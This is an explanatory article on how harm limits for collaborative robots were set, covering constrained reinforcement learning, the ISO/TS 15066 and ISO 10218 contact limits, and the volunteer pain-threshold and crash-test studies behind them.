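# Learning harm limits without causing harm: what physical human-robot interaction offers other AI systems

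## What does it mean to learn a harm limit without causing harm?

In physical human-robot interaction, a robot and a person share a space and may touch, either intentionally, as when a robot arm holds a panel while a fitter screws it down, or accidentally, as when someone's elbow swings back into a moving gripper. Factories traditionally kept people away from running robots. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) recounts how, over the past two decades, lighter arms with rounded edges have come into workplaces without cages, and engineers have had to decide how hard and how fast these machines may touch someone. They now have numerical limits based on experiments on volunteers. Chatbots and software agents (AI systems that act through computers, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files) can also do harm, mostly without touching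 anyone. How far the roboticists' methods would work for these systems is an open question.

Suppose a robot arm sets parts down in front of a seated worker, learns by trial and error how fast to move, and is rewarded for every second it saves. Above some speed, a knock on the worker's hand starts to hurt. That speed is a harm threshold: the level of exposure at which harm to one person begins, or pain, when pain is used as a proxy for harm. Ordinary trial and error finds such a threshold by crossing it. The robot would speed up until it hurt somebody and then slow down, and it would have to do this many times because people differ and one knock is poor evidence. To avoid causing this harm, the robot has to rely on knowledge that doesn't come from hitting the worker's hand, such as earlier measurements or a cautious way of moving that people already know to be safe.

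### Reward, cost and constraint

Reinforcement learning is the technical name for this kind of trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, to increase its total reward. Reward alone does not protect the hand, because even if a designer deducts points for every blow, a robot can still earn a higher total by striking the hand when that saves enough time.

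Researchers therefore often add a constraint, a condition that the learner must satisfy whatever reward it pursues. The usual form goes by the name of constrained Markov decision process. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write it in essentially this way:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

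- $\pi$ is the policy, the thing the agent is free to change.
- $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$: where the arm and the hand are, say, and what command goes to the motors.
- $r$ is the reward for that step, and $c$ is the cost, a second number that is never negative and that stands for harm or danger.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight.
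- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the expectation, an average over everything random: the starting state, the agent's own choices and the way the surroundings respond.
- $d$ is the most expected cost that the designer will accept.

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most $d$. Wendl and colleagues call $d$ a safety budget, while *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) calls it a "cost threshold". The second name is unfortunate because someone chooses $d$, and nothing guarantees that harm begins there. Wendl and colleagues also argue that keeping reward and cost separate stops an agent from improving its performance through harmful behaviour, but this is true only for harm that the cost $c$ captures.

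The word "expected" matters a good deal when the cost falls on a person. Suppose $c$ is the force of each contact in newtons, and leave discounting aside. Ten taps of 10 newtons and one blow of 100 newtons then cost the same, though a worker would hardly agree. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint, and some are much stricter. One of them requires that

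$$\Pr\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\big]=1\quad\text{at every step } t,$$

where $\xi$ is a ceiling on the cost of a single step. With $c$ as contact force and $\xi$ as the highest force that a hand may receive, this comes close to what robot safety rules demand, and no number of gentle taps can pay for the blow. Another version caps the probability that anything unsafe happens at all during a run. That problem is hard to solve directly, but Wachi and colleagues describe a way round it. The chance of at least one unsafe event can never exceed the expected number of unsafe events, so a designer who holds the expected number to 0.01 has also held the chance of even one to 0.01.

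These constraints do not yet cover the learning period, so a policy may meet them at the end of training after breaking them a thousand times. Safe exploration is stricter and requires the agent to stay within the constraints while it tries unfamiliar actions in order to learn. Wendl and colleagues number the learning episodes $n = 1, \dots, N$ and write $J_c(\pi_n)$ for the expected cost of the policy used in episode $n$. Safe exploration then requires $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every $n$. Reward has no such condition. If a robot is slow and clumsy for its first hundred episodes, that is a nuisance, and the lost reward only lowers the total.

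*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, sorts algorithms by whether they ensure safety only after convergence, when the policy has settled, or throughout training. Algorithms in the first group use soft penalties and let the agent explore freely. This makes learning efficient, but the policy may be unsafe until it converges. That is harmless in a simulator, where the robot can't hit a real person. Algorithms in the second group keep every intermediate policy safe, but they are more conservative because the agent can explore only a smaller set of states.

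In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safe exploration a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world. Wendl and colleagues write that methods with proofs of safety often struggle with large, general tasks, while methods that can handle such tasks typically fail to stay safe during learning. Their own method guarantees safety only with high probability, and it requires the designer to supply a safe seed, an action or policy known to be safe before learning starts.

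### Measuring, choosing and keeping inside

In the formulation of Wendl and colleagues, the agent doesn't know the dynamics, which are how its surroundings respond to an action. The cost function and $d$ are given as part of the problem, so the agent learns which movements lead to hard contact but not how hard a contact is allowed to be.

"Learning a harm limit" covers three tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is measuring where harm begins, which is empirical work and gives a range of thresholds because people and body parts differ. The second is choosing a limit, the value that a rule or controller may not exceed. This means deciding whether to protect the average person or nearly everyone, whether to draw the line at pain or at injury, and how much margin to leave. Two committees with the same data could reasonably choose different limits. The third is keeping a learner within the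 limit, which is engineering and can succeed completely even when the limit is bad. If harm starts at half the permitted force, a robot can hurt people without ever exceeding its limit.

In industrial robotics, different people do these tasks at different times. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on volunteers until the pressure became slightly painful. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used results like these to write a table of limits. Robot makers, installers and employers then make sure robots stay below these limits. One way is to use a safety filter, a layer outside the learner that changes or blocks any action that would break a constraint.

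OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes this everyday work in its technical manual. The integrator, the firm that fits a robot into a particular workplace, must ensure that a risk assessment is complete before the robot goes into service. The assessment identifies where on the body the robot could strike a worker and whether the worker could pull away. Before factory acceptance testing, someone then measures the force or pressure of each such contact and compares it with the permitted value. The employer must afterwards keep the installation unchanged. A quick check is to compare checksums, short codes that change when anyone alters a safety setting. ISO also requires a password or similar protection on those settings.

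The robot normally gets the limit as a setting and discovers nothing about pain. Zanella and colleagues observe that even reviews of robot safety often treat the limits as outside inputs and do not examine them. If such a robot also learns, it learns to work well within a limit that people fixed beforehand. Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot that stays switched off trivially satisfies the safety standards. The difficulty is being useful while staying within the limit, which is why the decision problem includes a reward as well as a cost.

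### Harm without contact

For chatbots and software agents, the harms at issue are mostly non-physical. They include distress, as when a conversation leaves someone feeling worse; dependence, when a person can no longer easily do without the system; deception; and loss of privacy. They also include damage to data, such as when an agent deletes files, and harm to people who never chose to deal with the system and may not know it exists.

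In the constrained decision problem, $c$ need not be a force. Wachi and colleagues list fine-tuning language models as an emerging use of safe reinforcement learning, with the aim of preventing toxic or discriminatory text while keeping answers helpful. The choice between versions of the constraint also applies to AI systems like these, and it probably matters more for them than for robots in a factory. An agent that deletes a firm's only backup does harm in a single step, like the 100-newton blow, and only a constraint on every step would catch it. A running total is better suited to a harm such as a user's dependence, which may build up over hundreds of conversations that are each harmless on their own.

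So the task of keeping a learner inside a limit already has a mathematical form for these systems. Robot makers could take both the measure and the limit from a published table, but here somebody has to decide what number represents an amount of distress, and how much distress is too much, before $c$ and $d$ mean anything.

### ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218

That table first appeared in February 2016, in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a 33-page document that engineers know by its number, ISO/TS 15066. "TS" stands for technical specification, a kind of ISO document that ranks below a full international standard. Work on it had begun in 2010, in a committee with members from 24 countries, according to the trade report *ISO issues guidance on using collaborative robots safely*. The specification has four modes of collaborative operation, which an installation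 may combine:

- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters the shared space, keeps its motors powered, and may start again once the person has left.
- In hand guiding, the person moves the robot directly, and it stays still unless the person does so.
- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors detect how near the person is, and the robot slows down or stops before contact can happen.
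- In power and force limiting, a moving robot may touch the person, but only with forces and pressures below the limits for the body part concerned.

According to Zanella and colleagues, power and force limiting is the only mode that accounts for physical contact. Its contact limits come in two sets, one for quasi-static contact and one for transient contact. Quasi-static contact is slow or lasting pressure, as when the robot clamps a hand against a table. Transient contact is an impact shorter than half a second, from which the body part can recoil.

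In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its general standard for industrial robots. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation for a particular job. Part 2 incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits were moved into Part 2's Annex M unchanged. Annex M is "informative", which in ISO's usage means that it gives guidance rather than binding requirements. The 2016 table was also informative, but the annex on separation distance is "normative", or binding.

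The drafters also dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the standard, as the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), shows. Only an application can now count as collaborative, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and task. Even a gentle arm is hazardous with a blade in its gripper. The change addresses the mistaken belief that these arms are safe by design. Zanella and colleagues warn that this belief leads firms to neglect other precautions, and OSHA points out that even a robot with a payload of 3 kilograms can do very dangerous work.

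ISO confirmed the 2016 document in 2022 and still lists it as current, though it has been marked "to be revised" since June 2025. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who led the working group behind both documents, expects the 2016 document to eventually become a standard of its own. In Europe, national standards that conflict with the new Part 2 must be withdrawn by March 2027.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) applies to industrial workplaces where the people present are working adults. It excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that the public can approach, so a designer of a care robot or a toy can use its limits but cannot claim that the committee meant them for patients or children. In its 2016 introduction, the committee wrote that the values for power and force limiting "are expected to evolve in future editions", but the 2025 standard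 carried them over unchanged into Annex M.

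## How was the force at which contact starts to hurt measured?

ISO had little data when it began work on its table of contact limits. Occupational physicians at the University of Mainz reviewed the literature in 2010 and found no systematic, standardised measurements of how much pressure hurts at different points of the body. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella organisation of Germany's workplace accident insurers, then funded two programmes of experiments on volunteers. The first ran in Mainz from 2011 to 2014 and supplied the pressure values for slow contact in ISO/TS 15066. The second ran from 2015 to 2019 at Fraunhofer IFF, an applied research institute in Magdeburg. It repeated part of the Mainz work and also tested impacts.

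Both programmes looked for pain onset, the point at which pressure on the body first feels slightly painful. A dummy can't report pain, so the experimenters had to cross this threshold on real people, which a robot learning beside a worker must not do. Much of the design was intended to keep each crossing small.

### Mainz: press until it hurts

Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 people who worked in metalworking firms. They pressed on 29 points from the forehead to the calf, having discussed the choice of points with robot specialists at the German standards institute. They left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, women's breasts because of their sensitivity, and the feet because factory workers wear safety shoes. The university's ethics commission approved the whole test design,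 according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map of the human body*.

DGUV's *Pain threshold map* used an algometer, a machine that pushes a plunger against the body and records the force. The plunger's face measured 14 by 14 millimetres and had rounded edges and corners. At most points the force rose by 5 newtons per second. At the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck it rose by only 2 newtons per second, partly because the bone of the temple is thin and a plunger slipping off the jaw could injure the mouth. When the pressure became just noticeably painful, the volunteer pressed a button and the plunger withdrew. The slow rise also limited the error from late reactions. Pressing the button half a second late would have added 2.5 newtons to the reading at most points, and 1 newton at the jaw.

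In early tests, a loose pressure-sensing film creased under a round plunger. The volunteers felt the creases as something sharp, so their thresholds came out too low. The team switched to a square plunger and glued a different film to it. *Measuring mechanical pain* (2015) describes a pilot study with ten volunteers that the team ran before the main study. In the main study, each person first had ten practice runs to learn the procedure and lose any fear of the machine. The team then took 87 measurements from each man and 84 from each woman, because they did not test women's chest muscles. They usually spread the measurements over two days, with frequent breaks.

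In DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, for example, the median was 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a large bottle of water, with a 10th percentile of 9 newtons and a 90th of 26. At the pad of the index finger on the non-dominant hand, the median was 58 newtons, with a 10th percentile of 35 and a 90th of 102. At both sites, the 90th percentile was almost three times the 10th. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age had only a minor effect.

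The experiment gave ten volunteers a total of 16 small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, about one for every 750 of its 12,047 measurements. None appeared in the first round of pressing, so pressing the same spot again may have contributed. Skin irritation and grazes were also rare. Muttray and colleagues concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping healthy people at these sites, but cautioned that this does not readily carry over to people who are ill.

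### Magdeburg: a hand crank and a pendulum

The Mainz measurements covered only slow pressure, but a robot can also strike someone. The 2016 values for blows and for clamping by blunt surfaces came from older literature, and ISO regarded them as provisional. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) set out to replace these values with measurements. They tested 112 volunteers in five successive groups and collected about 29,000 observations at 28 body points.

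For clamping they used an algometer from DGUV's institute, but an operator drove it with a hand crank. *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the programme's final report (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), gives safety as the reason for the crank. The rod advanced about a millimetre per second, and only while the volunteer held a three-position switch in its second position. At the first slight pain, the volunteer pushed the switch to the third position and the rod sprang back. The operator waited at least 45 seconds before pressing again, to let the spot recover.

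The team used two contact bodies. One was a copy of the Mainz plunger, which they call semi-sharp. The other was a blunt foam disc 30 millimetres across that spread the load evenly. They needed both because a small contact and a large one hurt for different reasons. Behrens and Pliske express the highest permissible force $F$ as a function of the contact area $A$:

$$F(A)=\begin{cases}\hat{p}\,A & \text{if } A\le \hat{A}\\[2pt] \hat{F} & \text{if } A>\hat{A}\end{cases}$$

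Here $\hat{p}$ is the pressure limit and $\hat{F}$ the force limit for that body part. When the contact area is smaller than $\hat{A}$, the pressure limit applies, so halving the area halves the permissible force. Above $\hat{A}$, the force limit applies, and a larger area no longer raises the permissible force. Nobody knows $\hat{A}$ in advance, so a robot's installer has to check both limits.

The blows were delivered by a pendulum, a weight hanging on parallel bars 0.8 metres long. The operator could load it up to 20 kilograms, and its top speed was 1.25 metres per second, about walking pace. A blow is too quick to stop halfway, so the operator began gently, caught the pendulum on the rebound, raised it to the next height and released it again about five seconds later. The operator repeated this until the volunteer said "stop" because the last blow had hurt.

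Each blow was faster than the one before by 0.05 metres per second, or by 0.01 on the head. The team chose equal steps of speed because of a simple model of the collision. If the tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, and a pendulum of mass $m$ arrives at speed $v$, all the energy of motion goes into compressing the spring, and the peak force is

$$F_{\max}=v\sqrt{k\,m}.$$

Force then grows in proportion to speed, so raising the speed in equal steps raises the force in equal steps, and the last blow exceeds the person's threshold by no more than one step. Behrens and colleagues concede that this is a considerable simplification, since real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs energy, but they cite earlier work in which the model estimated peak force well.

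The same formula explains why the heavy pendulum came first. In one session the team used about 16 kilograms and noted the speed at which the blow began to hurt. At least three days later they loaded the pendulum with about 6 kilograms and continued from that speed. This was safe because, by the spring model, the lighter weight hits with only about 60% of the force at the same speed. The team said they chose this order to save time, since they did not have to start again from the lowest speed. In the opposite order the shortcut would have been dangerous, because a volunteer who had just reached the painful speed with the light pendulum would then have been hit about 1.7 times as hard by the heavy one.

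### Who took part, and which body parts came first

The ethics committee of Otto von Guericke University in Magdeburg approved the protocol in April 2015 and considered changes for the later studies in 2017 and 2019. People who answered the advertisements came to a meeting where a researcher and a physician explained the study, and then had a week to sign up. They could refuse to sign the consent form without giving a reason. Physicians examined each candidate and turned away anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. They also ruled out tests on particular body parts, such as the lower back or a kneecap, for some of the people they accepted. A commercial insurer covered the volunteers against injury and never had to pay a claim.

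At each session the supervisor asked how the volunteer felt and postponed the tests if the answer was "not well". After each test the supervisor looked for swelling or bleeding under the skin. Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part in place, and the volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds. The masks and headphones were mainly there to keep the measurements accurate, because someone who sees a weight coming tenses up, and a tensed muscle can give a different reading.

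The order in which body parts were tested mattered most for safety. In a risk assessment written before the first study, the physicians told the team to begin with the arms and legs, which withstand outside loads well. The approach depended on the assumption that pain starts well before injury, and if that was wrong, the mistake would do the least harm on the limbs. When the forces that hurt there turned out to be far below those that cause severe injury, the physicians allowed the team to move on to other body parts. The team left the head, and blows to the breastbone, chest muscle and abdomen, until the last study.

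Stopping at the first slight pain was the volunteers' main protection, and it also provided the measurement. Behrens and colleagues report no injuries, not even slight skin damage, and no volunteer noticed any lasting tenderness.

### What to record when the threshold lies between two blows

With the crank, the switch marks the exact force at which pain began. The pendulum leaves a gap. Suppose a blow of 180 newtons doesn't hurt and the next, at 200 newtons, does. The person's threshold lies somewhere between the two, and no reading says where. Statisticians call this interval censoring. The team recorded the midpoint, 190 newtons, which can be wrong by up to 10 newtons in either direction. In general, with $L$ for the last painless reading and $R$ for the first painful one, they recorded

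$$z=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}(L+R) & \text{if pain began between two blows}\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}R & \text{if the very first blow hurt}\\[2pt] L & \text{if even the fastest blow did not hurt.}\end{cases}$$

The last rule is cautious, because a person who felt no pain at the pendulum's top speed has a higher threshold than the one recorded. The midpoint is less cautious because it can overstate a threshold. For example, a volunteer whose true threshold is 182 newtons is recorded at 190. Behrens and colleagues could have recorded $L$ every time, but then anyone who felt pain at the first blow would have been given a threshold of zero, and the final limits would have been lower than the team thought necessary. They relied on small steps to limit the error.

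As expected, people tolerated more force when the contact was short. With the foam disc, the average threshold at the pad of the index finger was 123 newtons for clamping and 306 for a blow. At the chewing muscle, it was 32 and 56. The limit for a blow was 1.1 to 2.7 times the limit for clamping, depending on the body part, whereas ISO's 2016 table doubles the clamping value throughout. Doubling is therefore too generous at some sites and too strict at others.

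### No tests on the neck

The physicians in Magdeburg excluded the neck muscle from testing. Nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and a load there could disturb them, so the volunteer might briefly lose consciousness and fall. The Mainz team had pressed on the same muscle, slowly and at the reduced rate. The teams probably differed partly because the Fraunhofer team in Magdeburg was also considering blows, which worried its physicians most.

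A table of limits still needs a value for the neck, and the team had to estimate one. In the 2019 report, Behrens and Pliske noticed that the Mainz force thresholds for the neck and the chewing muscle had similar distributions, with the neck's average 1.1 times as high. They multiplied their own chewing-muscle limits by 1.1. In 2022, Behrens and colleagues matched the neck to the temple instead, with a factor of 1.2. All four estimates went up:

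| Estimated neck limit | 2019, from the chewing muscle | 2022, from the temple |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping, force | 60 N | 70 N |
| Clamping, pressure | 30 N/cm² | 60 N/cm² |
| Blow, force | 80 N | 110 N |
| Blow, pressure | 60 N/cm² | 80 N/cm² |

The team had also recalculated its other limits by 2022, but most of the change comes from the choice of reference site. If the team had kept the chewing muscle as the reference site, the force for a blow would have been about 77 newtons. Both versions also assume that a ratio from slow-pressing tests in Mainz holds for blows, which neither team tested.

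A Korean study provides a partial check on these estimates. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) clamped 40 men in their twenties at all 29 sites, including the neck muscle. Three quarters of them first felt pain in the neck muscle by about 57 newtons, or 73 N/cm² with the smaller probe. That's close to both force estimates and a little above the higher pressure estimate, so the estimates seem reasonably accurate for slow contact. The limit for blows to the neck is still only an estimate.

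### Two laboratories, the same probe, different pressures

Fraunhofer's last group, six men and five women, served as a control. The team clamped them with the same shape of plunger as in Mainz to see whether the Mainz results would come out again. The forces roughly did, but the pressures did not. These are the medians at the two sites from earlier:

| Site | Force, Mainz | Force, Fraunhofer | Peak pressure, Mainz | Peak pressure, Fraunhofer |
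|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 15 N | 14 N | 66 N/cm² | 26 N/cm² |
| Index finger pad | 58 N | 47 N | 185 N/cm² | 53 N/cm² |

"Peak pressure" is the highest pressure anywhere under the plunger, and it can be much higher than the average. In the Mainz measurements at the chewing muscle, 15 newtons on a plunger face of about 1.9 square centimetres gives an average of only 8 N/cm², an eighth of the reported peak.

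Behrens and colleagues compared the two teams' 90th percentiles across the body, after adjusting their own figures to match the share of men in the Mainz group. On average, the Mainz pressures were almost three times as high. The teams nearly agreed at the forehead and the pelvic bone, where bone lies just under the skin. They disagreed most on soft tissue, especially the abdomen, where the figures were 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in Magdeburg.

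Behrens and colleagues also found the Mainz figures for the abdomen hard to reconcile with each other. The Mainz group reported a pressure of 335 N/cm² but a force threshold of 36 newtons. Soft tissue ought to spread the load, and if at least one square centimetre of the plunger carried it, that pressure would mean a force of about 335 newtons. This argument isn't quite conclusive, because it assumes that the pressure is even. One cell of the Mainz film covers about a square millimetre, and 335 N/cm² on a single cell takes only 3.5 newtons. The figures could both be right if the pressure is concentrated at a few points. The Mainz group's Geissler, Letzel and colleagues found something similar, reporting in *Pressure pain thresholds* that on soft tissue the pressure was higher around the plunger's corners. They also advise caution with the peak pressures at the abdomen, forehead, breastbone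 and spine, where repeated readings from the same person varied more.

The Mainz film had no sensors at the corners, so Muttray and colleagues calculated those values. They extended the trend in the readings next to each corner in a straight line to the middle of the corner, and assigned the result to imaginary sensors there. They also multiplied the readings on the curved edges, by up to 3.88 for the outermost rows, to allow for the angle at which the force met the surface. Finally, they rescaled all the pressures so that they added up to the measured force.

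Fraunhofer's film had the same blind spots, but in the 2019 analysis the team filled each gap with a straight line between the readings on either side. Such a line can't go above the higher reading, whereas extending a rising trend into a corner gives a value above both. If pressure rises towards the corners on soft tissue, the two methods will disagree most there, which is where the laboratories did disagree. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have proved it. Behrens and Pliske say only that Mainz may have analysed its data differently. The Fraunhofer team aren't certain of their own estimates either, because they ran out of money after starting a computer simulation of the forces in the corners. Their control group was also small, and they advanced the plunger at a constant speed, whereas Mainz had raised the force at a constant rate.

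Evidence from outside Germany supports Fraunhofer's thresholds over those from Mainz. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on 90 Korean men at 15 sites with a plunger of the same size, after the machine's safety had been checked on a dummy. At the abdomen their 90th percentile was 122 N/cm², compared with Fraunhofer's estimate of 71 for an all-male group, but across the sites the two data sets differed by only about 20% on average. Park and colleagues told volunteers to stop when pain reached 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they explained as half the worst pain of shutting a toe in a door. Thresholds measured that way should be higher than those for the first slight pain, yet they were still far below those from Mainz. The later trial by Han and colleagues agrees even more closely with Fraunhofer.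 Three quarters of their volunteers felt pain at the abdomen by 39 N/cm², and the matching figure from Fraunhofer's control group is 40.

ISO's limit for the abdomen is 140 N/cm², taken from the Mainz data. The highest of 38 readings there in Fraunhofer's control group was 131 N/cm². If Fraunhofer measured correctly, pressing at the ISO limit would have hurt all of those volunteers. Behrens and Pliske wrote in 2019 that they did not believe the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and strongly recommended their own limits for future standards. The committee still kept the Mainz values in the 2025 edition.

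How much this disagreement matters depends on the shape of the robot. If a rounded part presses evenly on 0.7 square centimetres of someone's abdomen, the formula above gives a maximum force of 98 newtons under ISO's pressure limit, but 27 newtons under the figure from Han and colleagues. For a broad, padded surface, the force limit is reached first, so the dispute makes no difference. If the Mainz peaks are high because of how the team calculated them, a tester who reads the pressure directly off a film will get lower numbers for the same contact and may pass a robot that hurts people.

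### Blows to people who are free to move

Park and colleagues photographed the skin after every test. They found pressure marks in 44% of cases and redness in 31%, but only four scratches. No volunteer reported damage that lasted until the next day. Unlike the others, Han and colleagues kept pressing after the first pain until the volunteer could bear no more. A few people bruised slightly, and a specialist judged that nobody needed treatment.

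Kyung Hee University, where both teams worked, also ran a trial using blows, and a researcher from Fraunhofer IFF helped to analyse the results. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) covers only the upper arm and the thigh, tested on 37 men aged 19 to 32. The researchers left out the hand and the pelvis because a blow might break a bone, and they avoided the area around the neck. Their pendulum could reach 3.3 metres per second, but they capped it at 2, based on an earlier study of injuries to minipig skin. They started at 0.8 metres per second and went up in steps of 0.1, twice the size of Fraunhofer's. Larger steps mean fewer blows for each volunteer, but the last blow can overshoot the pain threshold by more. Two volunteers had reddened skin on the thigh afterwards, and none had bruises.

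These volunteers weren't strapped down, which is closer to what happens in a factory. They sat in a chair for blows to the arm and stood holding a support for blows to the thigh. The force peaked about 30 to 40 milliseconds after contact, far too soon for anyone to react. The limits were higher than Fraunhofer's for the same body parts. The researchers attribute this mainly to the free limbs and the larger contact surfaces, and say the different mix of men and women probably mattered too. The force that hurts a thigh therefore depends on what hits it and how the person is standing. The team also tried to record pressure but discarded those data, because the film didn't cover the whole surface and was probably too slow for such short blows.

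In all of these trials, researchers deliberately caused volunteers slight pain. The volunteers had agreed to this and could stop it with a switch or a word. The worst harm any team reported was a few bruises. Because of these trials, a factory can look up roughly how much force makes contact start to hurt, instead of learning it from its workers' injuries.

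## Why is the line drawn at pain, and at whose pain?

The volunteers in Mainz and Magdeburg stopped each test at the first slight pain, and ISO's committee set its limits at that point. It could have set them higher, where bruises or fractures begin. It also had to pick one limit for each part of the body, although a force that hurts one person may barely bother another. Both decisions affect how fast a robot may move and how many people it may hurt.

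### Pain as an early warning

Pain is the first effect beyond discomfort that researchers can measure as pressure on the body rises. DGUV treats the pain threshold as a sign that mechanical overload is beginning. If pain always comes before damage, keeping a robot's contact below the pain threshold also prevents injury. Pain is also convenient for experimenters because a volunteer feels it at once and can stop the test, whereas a bruise may take a day to appear.

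Another possibility is to have two lines. Under DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the permitted strain may reach either the pain threshold or the onset of injury (swelling or a minor bruise), depending on the risk of a collision in the particular workplace. ISO/TS 15066 uses the pain threshold everywhere and permits no injury, however slight.

The gap between the force that causes pain and the force that causes injury is uncertain. From a few earlier studies on volunteers, the Fraunhofer team estimated that blunt injury starts at about three times the pain limit. The team proposes a pain limit of 250 newtons for a blow to the back of the hand, so by that estimate the first bruises would appear at around 750 newtons.

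Until recently nobody had checked that pain comes before injury. Park and colleagues assumed it in their tests on Korean men. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023), in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*, checked it by striking 22 volunteers with a pendulum at four places on the hand and arm, raising the intensity over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. In the conference slides *From Head to Toe*, Behrens and Elkmann (2019) give the wait between blows as more than seven days, compared with seconds in the pain tests. They also note that a visual check misses some injuries that an MRI scan finds, so any threshold based on a visual check may be too high.

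Behrens and colleagues concluded that pain limits give suitable protection against injury from blows, though not at every place they tested. They compared the pain limits with the 25th percentile of injury thresholds, the force at which a quarter of people already have a bruise or swelling. A pain limit can therefore pass this test and still allow injury in fewer than a quarter of people. The 2019 slides list the opposite observation, that pain thresholds exceeded injury thresholds. The later paper doesn't support that as a general rule, but it leaves exceptions.

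Force alone is also a poor guide to a blow's effects. Behrens and Elkmann show two filmed impacts from the injury tests, both at about 1 metre per second with a 16.5-kilogram pendulum. One reached 928 newtons with a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. The other reached only 292 newtons, but its peak pressure was 366 N/cm² and the pain rating was 4. A single ratio between pain and injury can't be right for every shape of contact.

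### Crash tests with dummies

Volunteers may agree to a bruise, but researchers can't keep raising the force until someone's jaw breaks, so they study worse injuries on surrogates, or stand-ins for people. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) began with the car industry's surrogate, the crash-test dummy. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger describe in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* how DLR drove its lightweight robot arm into a standard dummy at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club.

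They judged the blows partly by the Head Injury Criterion, the best-known measure of head injury in car testing. Its usual form is

$$\mathrm{HIC}=\max_{t_1,\,t_2}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

where $a(t)$ is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of a stretch of time in seconds. The calculation looks for the worst such stretch, up to 36 milliseconds long in the version DLR used. The exponent of 2.5 gives a violent jolt far more weight than a mild one. On the scale used in European car tests, a value of 650 means a 5% chance of serious injury, and 1,000 means 20%.

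The arm's results all fell in the lowest quarter of the band for very low injury, which surprised the roboticists but not the ADAC staff. DLR then tested three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. Certified crash tests were expensive, so it used a simplified mock-up of the dummy's head. The largest robot scored about the same as the one a tenth of its weight. When a robot much heavier than a head hits it, the head's resulting speed depends mainly on the robot's speed, so extra mass makes little difference. Even at 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot had only a 3.6% chance of causing serious injury by this measure.

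The sensors also recorded contact forces close to those that break facial bones, although the figures above, taken alone, would make a two-tonne robot seem almost harmless. In simulations of heavy robots, impacts at 0.5 to 1 metre per second broke most of the facial and skull bones that DLR considered. Only the forehead generally withstood impacts up to about 2 metres per second. The criterion misses these fractures because it uses the acceleration of the whole head, while a jaw breaks from the force at one spot. DLR concluded that the criterion was unsuitable for robots, which move much more slowly than the cars it was designed for and so never reach its critical values.

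Another danger arises when a person has a wall behind them, because a heavy robot needs some distance to brake. Tests on a free-standing head could not show this, so Haddadin and colleagues simulated blows at 2 metres per second to an upper jaw that could not move away. The bone breaks at about 660 newtons, and every robot in the simulation could break it. The lightweight arm reached 1,200 newtons and the largest robot 23,600. At 1 metre per second, the lightweight arm stayed just below the fracture force. The robot's mass had mattered little for a free head but mattered a great deal when the body part was clamped. With the chest clamped, the largest robot reached the top of the injury scale.

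Clamping can be dangerous even when a light robot moves slowly. As a jointed arm straightens, the same motor torque produces more force along its length, and in theory the force has no upper limit when the arm is fully straight. DLR calculated that its lightweight arm could break a clamped upper jaw starting more than 27 centimetres before it was fully straight. If the robot stopped as soon as it sensed an outside torque of 5% of the motors' maximum, the danger zone shrank to about 2 centimetres, which a programmer can block the arm from entering. The calculation assumed ideal sensing and an instant stop.

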